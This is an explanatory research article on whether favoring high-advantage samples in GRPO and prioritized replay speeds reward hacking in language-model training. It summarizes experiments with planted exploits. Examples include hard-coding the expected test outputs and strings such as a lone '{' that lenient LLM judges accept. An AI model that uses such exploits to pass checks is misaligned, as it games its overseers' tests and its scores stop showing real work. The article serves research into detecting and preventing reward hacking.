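# Does prioritizing high-advantage samples accelerate reward hacking?

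## Reward hacking and the ways training selects its samples

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which training raises a system's score while its performance on the intended task stops improving or gets worse. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. AI companies use this method to train large language models to write code, solve math problems and operate software.

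Many attempts provide little information, so much of this training uses methods that train more on attempts that look surprising or unusually successful. These methods often speed up learning. But where the score has a flaw, an attempt that exploits it can look just like a rare success, and the methods may then train more on that attempt.

### Proxy reward and true reward

The system being trained is the *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible output. One complete attempt at a task is a *rollout*. Designers can rarely measure what they want directly, so they train on a *proxy reward*, a substitute score from an automatic test, a judge model or a model of human preferences. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play a boat-racing game, with the game's points as the proxy. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the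 same three targets as they reappeared. It outscored human players by about 20 percent without finishing the race.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write Ĵ(π) for the average proxy return of a policy π, and J(π) for its average return under the true reward, the one the designers have in mind. The two rewards are *hackable* if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

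Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) while J(π′) < J(π).

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although cleaning the bedroom and kitchen is twice the useful work. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no set of rooms scores higher than a more useful set. But they proved that when every policy is compared, including those that randomize among actions, two rewards that rank policies differently are hackable unless one of them is constant. The theorem leaves open whether, and how soon, training reaches a policy that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, and the choice of samples can affect both.

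Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, apply the definition to training, saying that an update induces reward hacking if it raises the proxy return and lowers the intended return. But an exploit can also raise the score while the quality of the work stays flat, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, so it is safer to say that the intended return "stalls or falls".

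Suppose a coding model must write a function that returns the nth prime number, and the reward is 1 if the function passes three tests, for n = 1, 2 and 5. One rollout contains a working prime search. Another contains a function that returns 2, 3 and 11 for those inputs and 0 for everything else. Both earn the full reward. Code like this also appears in real training runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small language models on programming problems with visible example tests, and one rollout for a grid-coloring problem returned fixed answers for three grid sizes and 0 for all others.

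The hard-coded function is an *exploit*, a specific behavior that earns proxy reward without doing the task. The *verifier* accepts or rejects each rollout, and its *false-positive rate* for a given kind of wrong output is the share of those outputs it accepts. Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it and the verifier accepts it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiply the rate at which the starting policy produces an exploit by the verifier's false-positive rate for it, also measured on the starting policy, and call the product *exposure*. If the starting policy hard-codes answers in 1 percent of its rollouts and the verifier accepts 90 percent of those, a training step with 256 rollouts contains about 2.3 rewarded exploits on average. A selection rule cannot amplify an exploit until a rewarded example of it appears.

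### From rewards to updates

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of reasoning models as a loop in which the algorithm generates several rollouts for each task in a batch, scores them, updates the policy, and starts again with the updated policy. The update is usually a *policy gradient*. For each rollout, the algorithm computes a small change to the model's parameters that would make that rollout more probable. It multiplies this change by the rollout's *advantage*, which measures how much better the rollout scored than expected, and adds up the results across the batch. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and a larger advantage in either direction has a stronger effect.

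Methods differ in where the expectation comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second model to predict it, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares each with the rest:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

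Here r is the rollout's reward. When the reward comes only at the end of a rollout, every token (a word or piece of a word) in that rollout receives the same A.

If a verifier scores a group of eight rollouts 0 or 1 and accepts four, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each accepted rollout gets an advantage of +1 and each rejected one gets −1. If three of the accepted rollouts are genuine prime searches and the fourth is the hard-coded function, all four still get +1, because the formula doesn't depend on how a rollout earned its reward. If all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal, though generating it took just as much compute. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges advantages on prompts where the rewards hardly vary, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, so a lone success on a hard prompt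 gets a large advantage.

### Surprise and prioritized sampling

GRPO in its standard form discards rollouts after the update. Other algorithms keep past experience in a *replay buffer* and learn from each item several times. The item is often a single *transition*: a state, an action, the reward that came back and the state that followed. A common measure of how much a transition has to teach is its temporal-difference error, or *TD error*:

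δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the current estimate of future reward from state s, V(s′) is the same estimate for the next state, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose V(s) is 2, the step earns a reward of 1, and V(s′) is 4. With no discount (γ = 1), δ is 1 + 4 − 2 = 3, which is positive because the step went better than predicted.

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, treated the size of this error as a measure of surprise and replayed surprising transitions more often. Their rule gives item i the probability

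P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_j p_j^α

where p_i is the item's priority, in the simplest version the absolute value of δ plus a small constant that keeps every item in play. The exponent α sets how strongly priorities count. At α = 0 every item has the same chance, which is ordinary uniform sampling. At α = 1 the chance is exactly proportional to the priority. With two items of priority 4 and 1, the odds are even at α = 0 and 80 to 20 at α = 1; at 0.6, the value Schaul and colleagues settled on for this version, they are about 70 to 30. The method also includes importance sampling, a correction that shrinks the updates from items it draws too often.

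Prioritizing by TD error and prioritizing by advantage favor only some of the same samples. When the value estimates are accurate, the average TD error after an action equals that action's advantage, so a high priority can mark an unexpected success. It can equally mark an unexpected failure, because the priority uses the absolute value of the TD error. Prioritized replay also works with any other priority, including one that counts only successes. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it beyond games to language models and to models that also process images.

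### Four points of selection

A training run can favor some samples over others at four points. Before the policy generates any rollouts, a *curriculum* determines which tasks it attempts. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) reuses prompts that the policy currently solves about half the time, because advantages there are largest on average. Once the rollouts have scores, the advantage determines how much each one counts in the update. A replay rule may then determine which past rollouts to reuse. *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the example of ExGRPO, which mixes old rollouts into the new data and favors those from prompts of medium difficulty. Finally, engineers may filter the model's outputs by sampling many answers, keeping the highest-scoring ones and training the model to imitate them. Picking the best of several answers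 when a user asks a question is similar, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

*HeaPA* (2026) divides data selection for language models more coarsely, into choosing prompts and choosing rollouts. This division is useful for reward hacking because a curriculum, which chooses prompts, affects exploits indirectly by changing the tasks on which they compete with honest solutions, while weighting, replay and filtering act on the exploits directly.

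### What "accelerate" can mean

The claim that prioritization accelerates reward hacking could mean three things. *Onset*, the training step at which an exploit begins a sustained rise, may come earlier. The exploit may grow faster after onset. Or the run may end with a higher *hacked share*, the fraction of accepted rollouts that are exploits rather than correct solutions.

Reward hacking can start earlier in one run than in another and still spread more slowly. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model against a judge to which they had added one known bias at a time, such as a bonus for self-praise. In the six runs where hacking appeared, it began between steps 68 and 478. In five of them, its incidence then rose by at least 40 percent within 100 steps. The exception was a bias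 toward a particular text format, which the model began exploiting at step 301, before it began exploiting the self-praise bias on the same dataset at step 478. Exploitation of the format bias then grew more slowly. Wang and colleagues suspect that the format was hard to write, because the model before training produced it only 66 percent of the time when asked directly, compared with 95 percent for self-praise.

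Researchers also define onset differently. Lyu and colleagues record an onset when an exploit's share of test outputs is at least 5 percentage points above its starting level at two evaluations in a row. Deng and colleagues record one when half of all rollouts contain hacking. With the higher threshold, the time to onset includes more of the exploit's spread. A selection rule that doubled the speed of spread without changing when the exploit first appeared would therefore bring the halfway mark forward considerably, and the 5-point mark much less.

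Comparing the final hacked share of two runs means little until both have leveled off, because before then a run that merely started hacking earlier will have a higher share. Baroian and Berger saw the same kind of early lead in ordinary accuracy, which rose faster at first under their method and then converged with the baseline.

### A fair comparison

Testing all three claims requires runs with the same starting policy, reward and amount of training, some with prioritization and some without. Schaul and colleagues tested prioritized replay on Atari video games in nearly this way, though they measured game scores and not hacking. They kept the network, learning algorithm and memory of their baseline and changed the rule for drawing samples. They also cut the step size to a quarter, because high-error samples produce larger updates. Without some such adjustment, a prioritized run might hack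 sooner just because it takes bigger steps.

Comparisons at "the same amount of training" also need to specify whether training is measured in computing time or in updates. A curriculum that avoids useless prompts gets more learning out of each hour of computing, so it could make reward hacking start after fewer hours but not after fewer updates. To measure the effect of a single new transition on a fixed budget, Opryshko and colleagues copy the learner, give the transition to only one copy, train both for the same number of updates, and compare the results.

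Chance is another obstacle because repeated runs of the same recipe can start reward hacking at quite different steps. Deng and colleagues used five real runs to predict the median onset of five more runs of the same recipe, and the prediction was off by 23.5 percent on average. If a handful of prioritized runs started hacking 20 percent earlier, that would therefore be weak evidence that prioritization accelerates reward hacking.

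Even a clear result on onset would not show whether prioritization favors exploits or speeds up all learning equally. Let c(t) be the share of rollouts that solve the task at step t, and h(t) the share that are accepted exploits. If the verifier accepts every correct solution, the hacked share of accepted rollouts is h/(h + c). A rule that makes all learning k times as fast replaces these curves with c(kt) and h(kt). Onset moves from step T to step T/k, but the hacked share at any given level of honest success stays the same. Suppose uniform sampling reaches onset at step 200, when the model honestly solves 60 percent of its tasks, and prioritization reaches onset at step 100. If the model still solves 60 percent by then, an engineer who stops training there gets the same honest success rate in half the steps. If the model solves only 40 percent, prioritization has favored the exploit.

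Whether one training method appears to hack faster than another can depend on how progress is measured. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. A large reward model served as the true reward. Measured by KL divergence, which is how far a policy's output probabilities have moved from their starting point, reinforcement learning improved and overoptimized more slowly than best-of-n. Plotted against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between proxy and true reward and peaked at a higher true reward. For prioritization, the hacked share should therefore be compared at equal honest accuracy as well as at equal training steps. Deng and colleagues report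 a figure close to this, the rate of correct code without hacking that a run achieves before hacking begins.

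## How a rare exploit comes to dominate an update

When a verifier scores every rollout 0 or 1, a rollout's GRPO advantage depends on only two things: whether the verifier accepted it, and the acceptance rate q, the share of its group that the verifier accepted. The group mean is q. An accepted rollout lies 1 − q above the mean and a rejected one lies q below it, so the variance is q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q², which simplifies to q(1 − q). Dividing each distance by the standard deviation, √(q(1 − q)), gives the two formulas in *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026):

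A = √((1 − q)/q) for an accepted rollout

A = −√(q/(1 − q)) for a rejected rollout

For a group of eight they work out as follows.

| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted rollout | Advantage of each rejected rollout | Accepted rollouts' advantages, added up | Advantage of each accepted rollout without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 | 0.75 |
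| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.77 | −1.29 | 3.87 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 | 0.13 |

In a group of eight attempts, a lone success gets an advantage of about 2.65, while each of five successes gets about 0.77. If the hard-coded prime function is the only attempt in its group to pass the three tests, it counts 3.4 times as much in the update as a working program from a group where five attempts passed.

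Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared distances by 7 instead of 8. The advantage of an accepted rollout is then √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), the version Lyu and colleagues use. This makes every advantage about 6 percent smaller without changing the ratios between them. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form √((K − 1)(K − k)/(Kk)) for a group of size K with k accepted rollouts. By this formula, a lone success has an advantage of 2.47 in a group of 8 and 3.75 in a group of 16, so larger groups give a rare success more weight.

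Dividing by the standard deviation accounts for only part of the gap. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, and *GDPO* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3.2 does the same. An accepted rollout then has an advantage of 1 − q, so a lone success in a group still counts 2.3 times as much as each success in a group with five.

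The table also shows that a single rare success has a limited effect on an update. Its group contributes a total positive advantage of 2.65, less than the 3.87 from a group with five successes. An exploit can therefore make up a large part of an update only if it accounts for many of the lone successes in the batch.

### What prioritized replay adds

Plain GRPO uses each rollout once. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, store individual rollouts and resample them with probability proportional to |A|^α. This is Schaul and colleagues' rule with the size of the advantage as the priority.

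The advantage then counts twice. It determines how often the algorithm draws a rollout, and it multiplies the rollout's gradient each time. The expected push from a stored rollout is therefore proportional to

|A|^α × |A| = |A|^(1+α)

At α = 1, the algorithm draws a lone success 3.4 times as often as one of five successes, and each draw has 3.4 times the effect, so the lone success has 11.7 times the influence. At α = 0.5, it has 6.3 times the influence. A full importance-sampling correction would cancel the difference in how often samples are drawn, leaving influence proportional to |A|. Yoo and colleagues omit it because they want the buffer to favor high-advantage rollouts. They chose α = 0.5 after finding that α = 1 reduced the share of problems the model solved in at least one of several tries.

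Consider 100 accepted rollouts, all from groups of eight. Ten are lone successes, and five of those ten are exploits. The other 90 come from groups with five successes each, and none of them is an exploit. Exploits are 5 percent of the accepted rollouts by count. Under plain GRPO, their share of the positive update weight is

(5 × 2.65) / (10 × 2.65 + 90 × 0.77) ≈ 14 percent

Replay with α = 0.5 corresponds to raising each advantage to the power 1.5, which gives a share of 21 percent. Replay with α = 1 corresponds to squaring it, which gives 28 percent. Both figures assume updates made entirely of replayed rollouts. Yoo and colleagues keep all the fresh rollouts and add half as many replayed ones, so with α = 0.5 the combined share would fall between 14 and 21 percent.

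The example assumes that every rollout's gradient is equally large before the advantage multiplies it. In practice, unlikely outputs tend to have larger gradients. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved that the size of the gradient from a token with probability π has upper and lower bounds proportional to 1 − π. If the gradient scales with 1 − π, a token the model had a 1 percent chance of choosing produces about ten times the gradient of one it had a 90 percent chance of choosing. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, updating it only on tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed its output probabilities in nearly the same pattern as updating it on all tokens.

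A model that seldom hard-codes answers has to pick at least one unlikely token to start doing so, and that token will weigh heavily in the update. An unlikely first step in a correct proof will also weigh heavily. This effect therefore amplifies rare behavior in general and does not favor exploits over equally rare legitimate solutions.

### Exploits gain only where acceptance is low

GRPO computes advantages from rewards alone, so the five correct lone successes in the example get the same boost as the five exploits. Exploits still gain relative to correct solutions overall, because they make up half of the lone successes and none of the other successes. In general, the exploits' share of the update exceeds their share of the accepted rollouts only if |A|^(1+α) is larger on average for exploits than for correct solutions. With a 0/1 reward, this requires exploits to be concentrated in groups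 with low acceptance rates.

Moving the same five exploits into the groups with five successes reverses the result. All ten lone successes are now honest, and every increase in prioritization shrinks the exploits' share.

| Where the 5 exploits are | Share by count | Mean subtraction only | Plain GRPO | Replay, α = 0.5 | Replay, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All among the 10 lone successes | 5% | 10% | 14% | 21% | 28% |
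| In proportion across both kinds of group | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| All among the 90 from groups with five successes | 5% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 3.3% | 2.4% |

The pattern in the first row makes sense because returning fixed answers for three test inputs takes about the same effort however hard the programming problem is, while correct solutions become scarcer as problems get harder. The hard-coded function shares its group with several real solutions on an easy problem, but may be the only rollout to pass on a hard one. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, exploits became established only on hard prompts.

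But other flaws would produce a different pattern. A judge that gives extra credit for self-praise may do so on every prompt, which would spread the exploit evenly. And if a verifier is so lax on one prompt that it accepts nearly everything, the high acceptance rate means each exploit there gets a small advantage.

Li and colleagues measured how often accepted rollouts were hacks during real training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on LeetCode programming problems, sampling rollouts in groups of 16. The grader would run a test function supplied by the model. Their runs started from a point where 24 percent of rollouts were already hacks. At each step, they checked about a third of the accepted rollouts with a stronger verifier. In some runs they took these from the groups with the fewest accepted rollouts, and in others from randomly chosen groups. Over the first five steps, hacks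 made up 55 to 63 percent of the checked rollouts from low-acceptance groups, compared with 44 to 46 percent of those from random groups.

Hacks were more common where acceptance was low, but only by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.4. In the worked example the factor is ten, because exploits make up half of the lone successes and 5 percent of all accepted rollouts. The smaller difference that Li and colleagues found would increase the exploits' share of the update much less. However, their runs began after hacking was well established, and the difference may have been larger when the exploit was new.

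### The advantage shrinks as the exploit spreads

A successful exploit raises the acceptance rate of the groups it appears in, which reduces its advantage. If one rollout in a group of eight uses the exploit and nothing else passes, that rollout gets an advantage of 2.65. The advantage of each exploiting rollout falls to 1 when four use it, 0.38 when seven do, and zero when all eight do.

The exploit can still spread faster for a while, because more rollouts reinforce it. Their advantages add up to 2.65 when one rollout in the group uses the exploit, 4 when four do, and 2.65 again when seven do, so the total reinforcement is strongest when about half the group uses it.

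Many verifiers accept an exploit only some of the time. Suppose the verifier accepts it with probability f, in a group whose acceptance rate is q. The exploit earns the positive advantage with probability f and the negative one with probability 1 − f. Adding the two gives an expected advantage of

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

The exploit has a positive expected advantage only if the verifier accepts it more often than it accepts the group's other rollouts. If the verifier accepts the exploit 90 percent of the time (f = 0.9), its expected advantage is 2.3 in a group where one rollout in eight passes, 0.57 where five in eight pass, and zero where 90 percent pass. In one run reported by Lyu and colleagues, the judge accepted text that mimics a system message 30 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the starting model's answers overall. That works out to an expected advantage of only 0.09,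 and the pattern never spread.

The formula also explains how one exploit can displace another. Once the first exploit makes up most of each group, the group's acceptance rate approaches that exploit's own acceptance rate. A second exploit can then become more common only if the verifier accepts it more often than the first and the policy still produces it.

In the LeetCode runs where auditing failed to stop the hacking, Li and colleagues found that hacks became more concentrated in groups where most rollouts were accepted. At first, about half of all hacks were in groups with at least 12 of 16 rollouts accepted, and later more than 80 percent were. An accepted rollout in such a group has an advantage of at most 0.56. At that later stage, the groups with the fewest accepted rollouts contained no more hacks than randomly chosen groups.

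Prioritizing by advantage should therefore boost an exploit most while it is still rare. Hacking would start earlier and spread faster at first, but the final share of hacked rollouts would change less. Late in a run, prioritization favors different rollouts. When seven rollouts in a group of eight are exploits, the one the verifier rejected has the largest absolute advantage, at −2.65. If that rollout was a real but failed attempt at the problem, replaying it teaches the model to make fewer such attempts.

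### Small side rewards at full strength

If the verifier rejects all eight rollouts, a 0/1 reward produces no update. But many training runs add small rewards for tidy formatting or correct tool use, and when every rollout in a group fails, these may be the only part of the reward that varies.

Let rollout i earn a side reward of λb_i, where b_i measures the behavior and λ is the weight the designers gave it. Both the distance from the group mean and the standard deviation contain the factor λ, so it cancels:

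A = λ(b_i − b̄) / (λσ_b) = (b_i − b̄) / σ_b

Here b̄ and σ_b are the group's mean and standard deviation of b. Suppose eight programs all fail their tests and one of them earns a bonus of 0.01 for a neat comment at the top. Its advantage is 2.65, the same as a lone correct program would get. Cutting the bonus to 0.001 doesn't change that advantage. The size of the bonus begins to matter only when it is comparable to the small constant, often around one millionth, that implementations add to the denominator.

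In a group where four programs pass and four fail, the same 0.01 bonus shifts an advantage by only about 0.02, because most of the variation in reward comes from whether a program passes the tests. *MO-GRPO* (2025) states the general rule that when several rewards are added together, the GRPO advantage depends most on the reward with the highest variance. On prompts that the policy always fails, the main reward has no variance.

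Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the effect on agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. An agent earned 10 points for completing a task. It also predicted what it would observe next, and earned a small side reward whenever its predictions became more accurate. With the usual division by the standard deviation, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly and completing almost no tasks. They had drifted toward familiar states where the next observation was easy to guess.

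Wang then set the weight of the side reward to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The amplified advantages had magnitudes of 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend, and final success was 0 or 1 percent in all three runs. The advantages could exceed 2.65 because Wang's software normalized each step of an attempt separately, pooling up to about 200 steps at a time.

Removing the division alone brought success back to 51.6 percent, against 49.5 percent for an agent with no side reward. Keeping the division but dropping the groups where every attempt failed gave 39.6 percent. Each result comes from a single run, but the gap between roughly 0 and 50 percent is far too large to explain by chance variation between checkpoints. In another run, Wang replaced the side reward with random noise of the same variance, which the agent could not influence. Success fell to 23.4 percent, but the agent did not collapse. So amplifying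 irrelevant differences was harmful by itself, but the agent collapsed completely only with a reward it could learn to raise.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify a difference that favors honest work. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) analyzes a model that can either bluff, for a guaranteed reward of b, or attempt a real refutation, for a reward of r if it is valid. Suppose r is only slightly larger than b and all the attempts in a group are valid. The rewards then differ by only r − b, but the division turns this small difference into a large push toward attempting a refutation.

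With noisy continuous scores, the division can enlarge meaningless differences. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both quality and diversity when the reward was a learned preference score. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) recommends adjusting the division for image generators, arguing that overestimated advantages increase the risk of reward hacking.

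### When the hacked share grows

Ordinary training can favor exploits over correct solutions even without prioritization. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives conditions under which this happens. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks.

The analysis assumes *gradient flow*, an idealized form of training in which the parameters move continuously in the direction that raises average acceptance fastest. There is no sampling noise, no division by the standard deviation and no replay. The mix of prompts and the verifier stay fixed, and the verifier accepts every correct solution.

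With c and h again the shares of correct rollouts and accepted exploits, the overall acceptance rate is q = c + h and the hacked share is s = h/q. Then c = q(1 − s), and by the product rule the rate of change of c is

(1 − s) × (rate of change of q) − q × (rate of change of s)

Under gradient flow, q never falls. Training therefore raises the reward while lowering correctness exactly when, at some moment,

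q × (rate of change of s) > (1 − s) × (rate of change of q)

This is Moya and colleagues' Proposition 3.1. The left side is the correctness lost as exploits take a larger share of the accepted rollouts, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more rollouts overall. Suppose q rises from 0.50 to 0.52. If s rises from 0.20 to 0.22, correct solutions go from 40 percent of rollouts to about 40.6 percent, so the model improves even though exploits make up more of its accepted rollouts. If s rises to 0.25 instead, correct solutions fall to 39 percent.

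Proposition 3.2 concerns whether s grows in the first place. Let v_H be the gradient of the log-probability of producing an accepted exploit, in other words the direction in which to move the parameters to make exploits more likely. Let v_C and v_N be the same for correct and rejected rollouts. The hacked share grows if and only if

(v_H − v_C) · (v_C − v_N) + s‖v_H − v_C‖² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the first term *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive when a change that favors correct rollouts over rejected ones also favors exploits over correct rollouts. For instance, a coding model might learn from correct programs to pay closer attention to the example tests in the prompt, which could help it hard-code the expected outputs more than it helps it solve the problem. Leakage can also be negative, in which case the change favors correct rollouts over exploits.

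The second term, *hack bias*, is never negative. It arises because exploits contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of the accepted rollouts. This creates a feedback loop, since a larger hacked share strengthens the hack bias, which in turn favors a still larger share. The hacked share won't necessarily keep growing, because the three directions also change as the model trains. But the reward does not counteract the loop, because the verifier gives accepted rollouts the same reward whether or not they are hacked.

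The simplest case has one prompt and three possible outputs (one correct, one exploit and one rejected), each with its own adjustable parameter. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2s, so the hacked share grows only if s is above one half. The accepted output that is already more common gains share, and an exploit at 5 percent of accepted rollouts would become rarer. In a neural network, many prompts and kinds of answer share one set of parameters, so the threshold can be much lower or higher.

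Moya and colleagues found a lower threshold in a small simulated problem. When the hacked share started at 0.3, it grew, and correctness rose at first and then fell. With a starting share of 0.1, correctness and reward both improved, and with 0.5, correctness fell throughout. They also used GRPO to train a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. The prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying it. Before GRPO, they trained the model on examples that included equal numbers of correct answers and hacks. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

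This analysis doesn't include prioritization, but the growth condition suggests how it would enter. Within a single prompt, prioritization can't change the balance between exploits and correct solutions, because all accepted rollouts in a group have the same advantage. It can only change how much different prompts count. A rough way to include this is to replace s in the hack-bias term with the exploits' share of the update weight. In the worked example with exploits among the lone successes, that raises s from 0.05 to 0.14 under GRPO and to 0.28 under replay with α = 1.

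Suppose leakage equals −0.1 times ‖v_H − v_C‖². The hacked share then grows only if the weighted share is above 0.1. The exploit would fade at 0.05 and spread at 0.14, so prioritization would determine whether it spreads as well as how fast. This calculation is approximate, because weighting hard prompts more heavily also changes the average directions v_H, v_C and v_N. If the exploits are instead in the groups with five successes, replay with α = 1 lowers the weighted share to 0.024, and the exploit would fade faster than it would without prioritization.

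## Experiments that plant an exploit and watch it spread

The calculations so far predict that an exploit gains most where honest successes are rare, because each accepted exploit then gets a large advantage. To test this, researchers need to know which exploit to look for and how common it was before training. Several groups have therefore planted one, either in the data that shaped the starting policy or in the reward, and measured how it spread. None compared prioritized with uniform sampling, but they varied how often the policy produced the exploit, how often the reward accepted it and how hard the honest task was, which helps show what a selection rule could speed up.

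### Fourteen empty answers and seven judges

In the most careful of these experiments, Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on math problems with whole-number answers. The only reward came from a second language model, the judge, which compared the first model's answer with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept responses that contain no answer. Lyu and colleagues collected 14 kinds of these responses, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", text that mimics a system message, and a bare claim that the answer is correct. They tried one example of each kind on every judge they tested, using 471 problems. One judge accepted "{" on 63 percent of the problems, while the strictest accepted each string on at most 0.4 percent.

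Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses were any of the 14 kinds of answer, so Lyu and colleagues made them more frequent through fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They took 2,000 of the model's own correct answers and replaced some of them with the strings, giving each string a dose of 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples. They did this for three sets of examples, rotating the doses so that every string received every dose once. A judge's false-positive rate for a string doesn't depend on the dose, so this design separates how often the policy writes a string from how often the judge accepts it.

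The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps. Each step used 32 prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt. Twenty-four of the runs covered every combination of four judges, three starting policies, and two prompt pools, one hard and one easy. Nine more used three other judges on hard prompts, and three control runs used a policy fine-tuned without any of the strings. Before training, Lyu and colleagues calculated each string's exposure, expressed here as the expected number of rewarded copies per training step.

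### Exposure predicts which exploit comes first

At least one string spread in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 the string with the highest exposure spread first. The string with the highest false-positive rate spread first in only six of those runs, and the string the policy wrote most often spread first in two. In five of the 12, the first string to spread ranked highest on neither factor. No strings spread in the three control runs.

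A judge's general accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a policy will learn to exploit it. One of the judges was a fine-tuned version of another, and it graded the policy's ordinary answers with 97.9 percent accuracy, compared with 93.3 percent for the original. But the fine-tuned judge also accepted "{" on 63 percent of problems, while the original accepted it on 13 percent. On hard prompts, the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

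The planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than ordinary training data would contain. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs with only two strings, which made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. They chose each pair so that the policy wrote one string more often and the judge accepted the other more often. Exposure predicted which string would spread first in all six runs. In four of them, the policy wrote that string 3.6 to 5.6 times as often as the other, although the judge accepted it less often. In the other two, the policy wrote it only about three quarters as often, but the judge accepted it three times as often.

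They also ran four tests in which a rule rejected one string outright, as a software patch might. Exposure predicted three of the four outcomes. The exception was the text that mimics a system message, which the judge accepted barely more often than the policy's ordinary answers.

Lyu and colleagues also found that the onset step was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. Their fitted curve puts onset near step 138 for a string with two rewarded copies per step, and near step 68 for one with four. The strings that spread had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before onset. The forecasts were imprecise, however. For one of the two-string runs, the predicted onset was step 82, with a range from 44 to 153, and the actual onset was step 60. All six two-string runs started hacking earlier than the central forecast.

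All of this evidence comes from one small policy, and the 33 runs with planted strings shared three starting policies, so they are not 33 independent tests. Counting each starting policy once, including those from the two-string runs, gives nine cases. Exposure predicted the outcome correctly in all nine, the false-positive rate in two, and the policy's own writing rate in four.

Exposure did not predict which exploit would last. In six runs, a second string spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. In one of these runs, "{" took hold at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50. By step 300, "Thought process:" had replaced "{", although its exposure before training was a third as high. A selection rule that helps the first exploit spread sooner may therefore have little effect on which exploit dominates at the end.

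### Exploits spread only on hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues built the two pools of prompts by sampling the original model eight times on each problem. The hard pool held problems it had solved once or twice, and the easy pool held those it had solved five to seven times. With planted strings, exploitation appeared in 12 of 21 runs on hard prompts and in none of 12 runs on easy prompts. In each of twelve pairs, the two runs shared a judge and starting policy and differed only in the pool. An exploit spread only on the hard prompts in seven pairs and only on the easy prompts in none. If the pool made no difference, a split this uneven would have a probability of about 1.6 percent.

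Low exposure does not explain why strings did not spread on easy prompts. Exposure there reached 9.4 rewarded copies per step, while on hard prompts in the same experiment, strings spread from exposures as low as 1.92. The judges were no stricter on easy prompts either, accepting 14.7 percent of the empty answers in both the easy and hard pools.

Lyu and colleagues point to the size of the advantage to explain why exploits did not spread on easy prompts. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23 percent of all responses on hard prompts and 61 to 67 percent on easy ones. An accepted exploit's advantage was therefore about 2.6 times as large on a hard prompt (1.7 to 2.0) as on an easy one (0.7 to 0.8). If this explanation is right, a rule that favors high-advantage samples should make hacking start sooner.

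But the experiment does not isolate the effect of advantage size, partly because the two pools mix problems from two sources in different proportions. Lyu and colleagues did not train on pools drawn from a single source. The gap in acceptance rates remained when they looked at one source alone, so the difference in sources is probably not the whole explanation.

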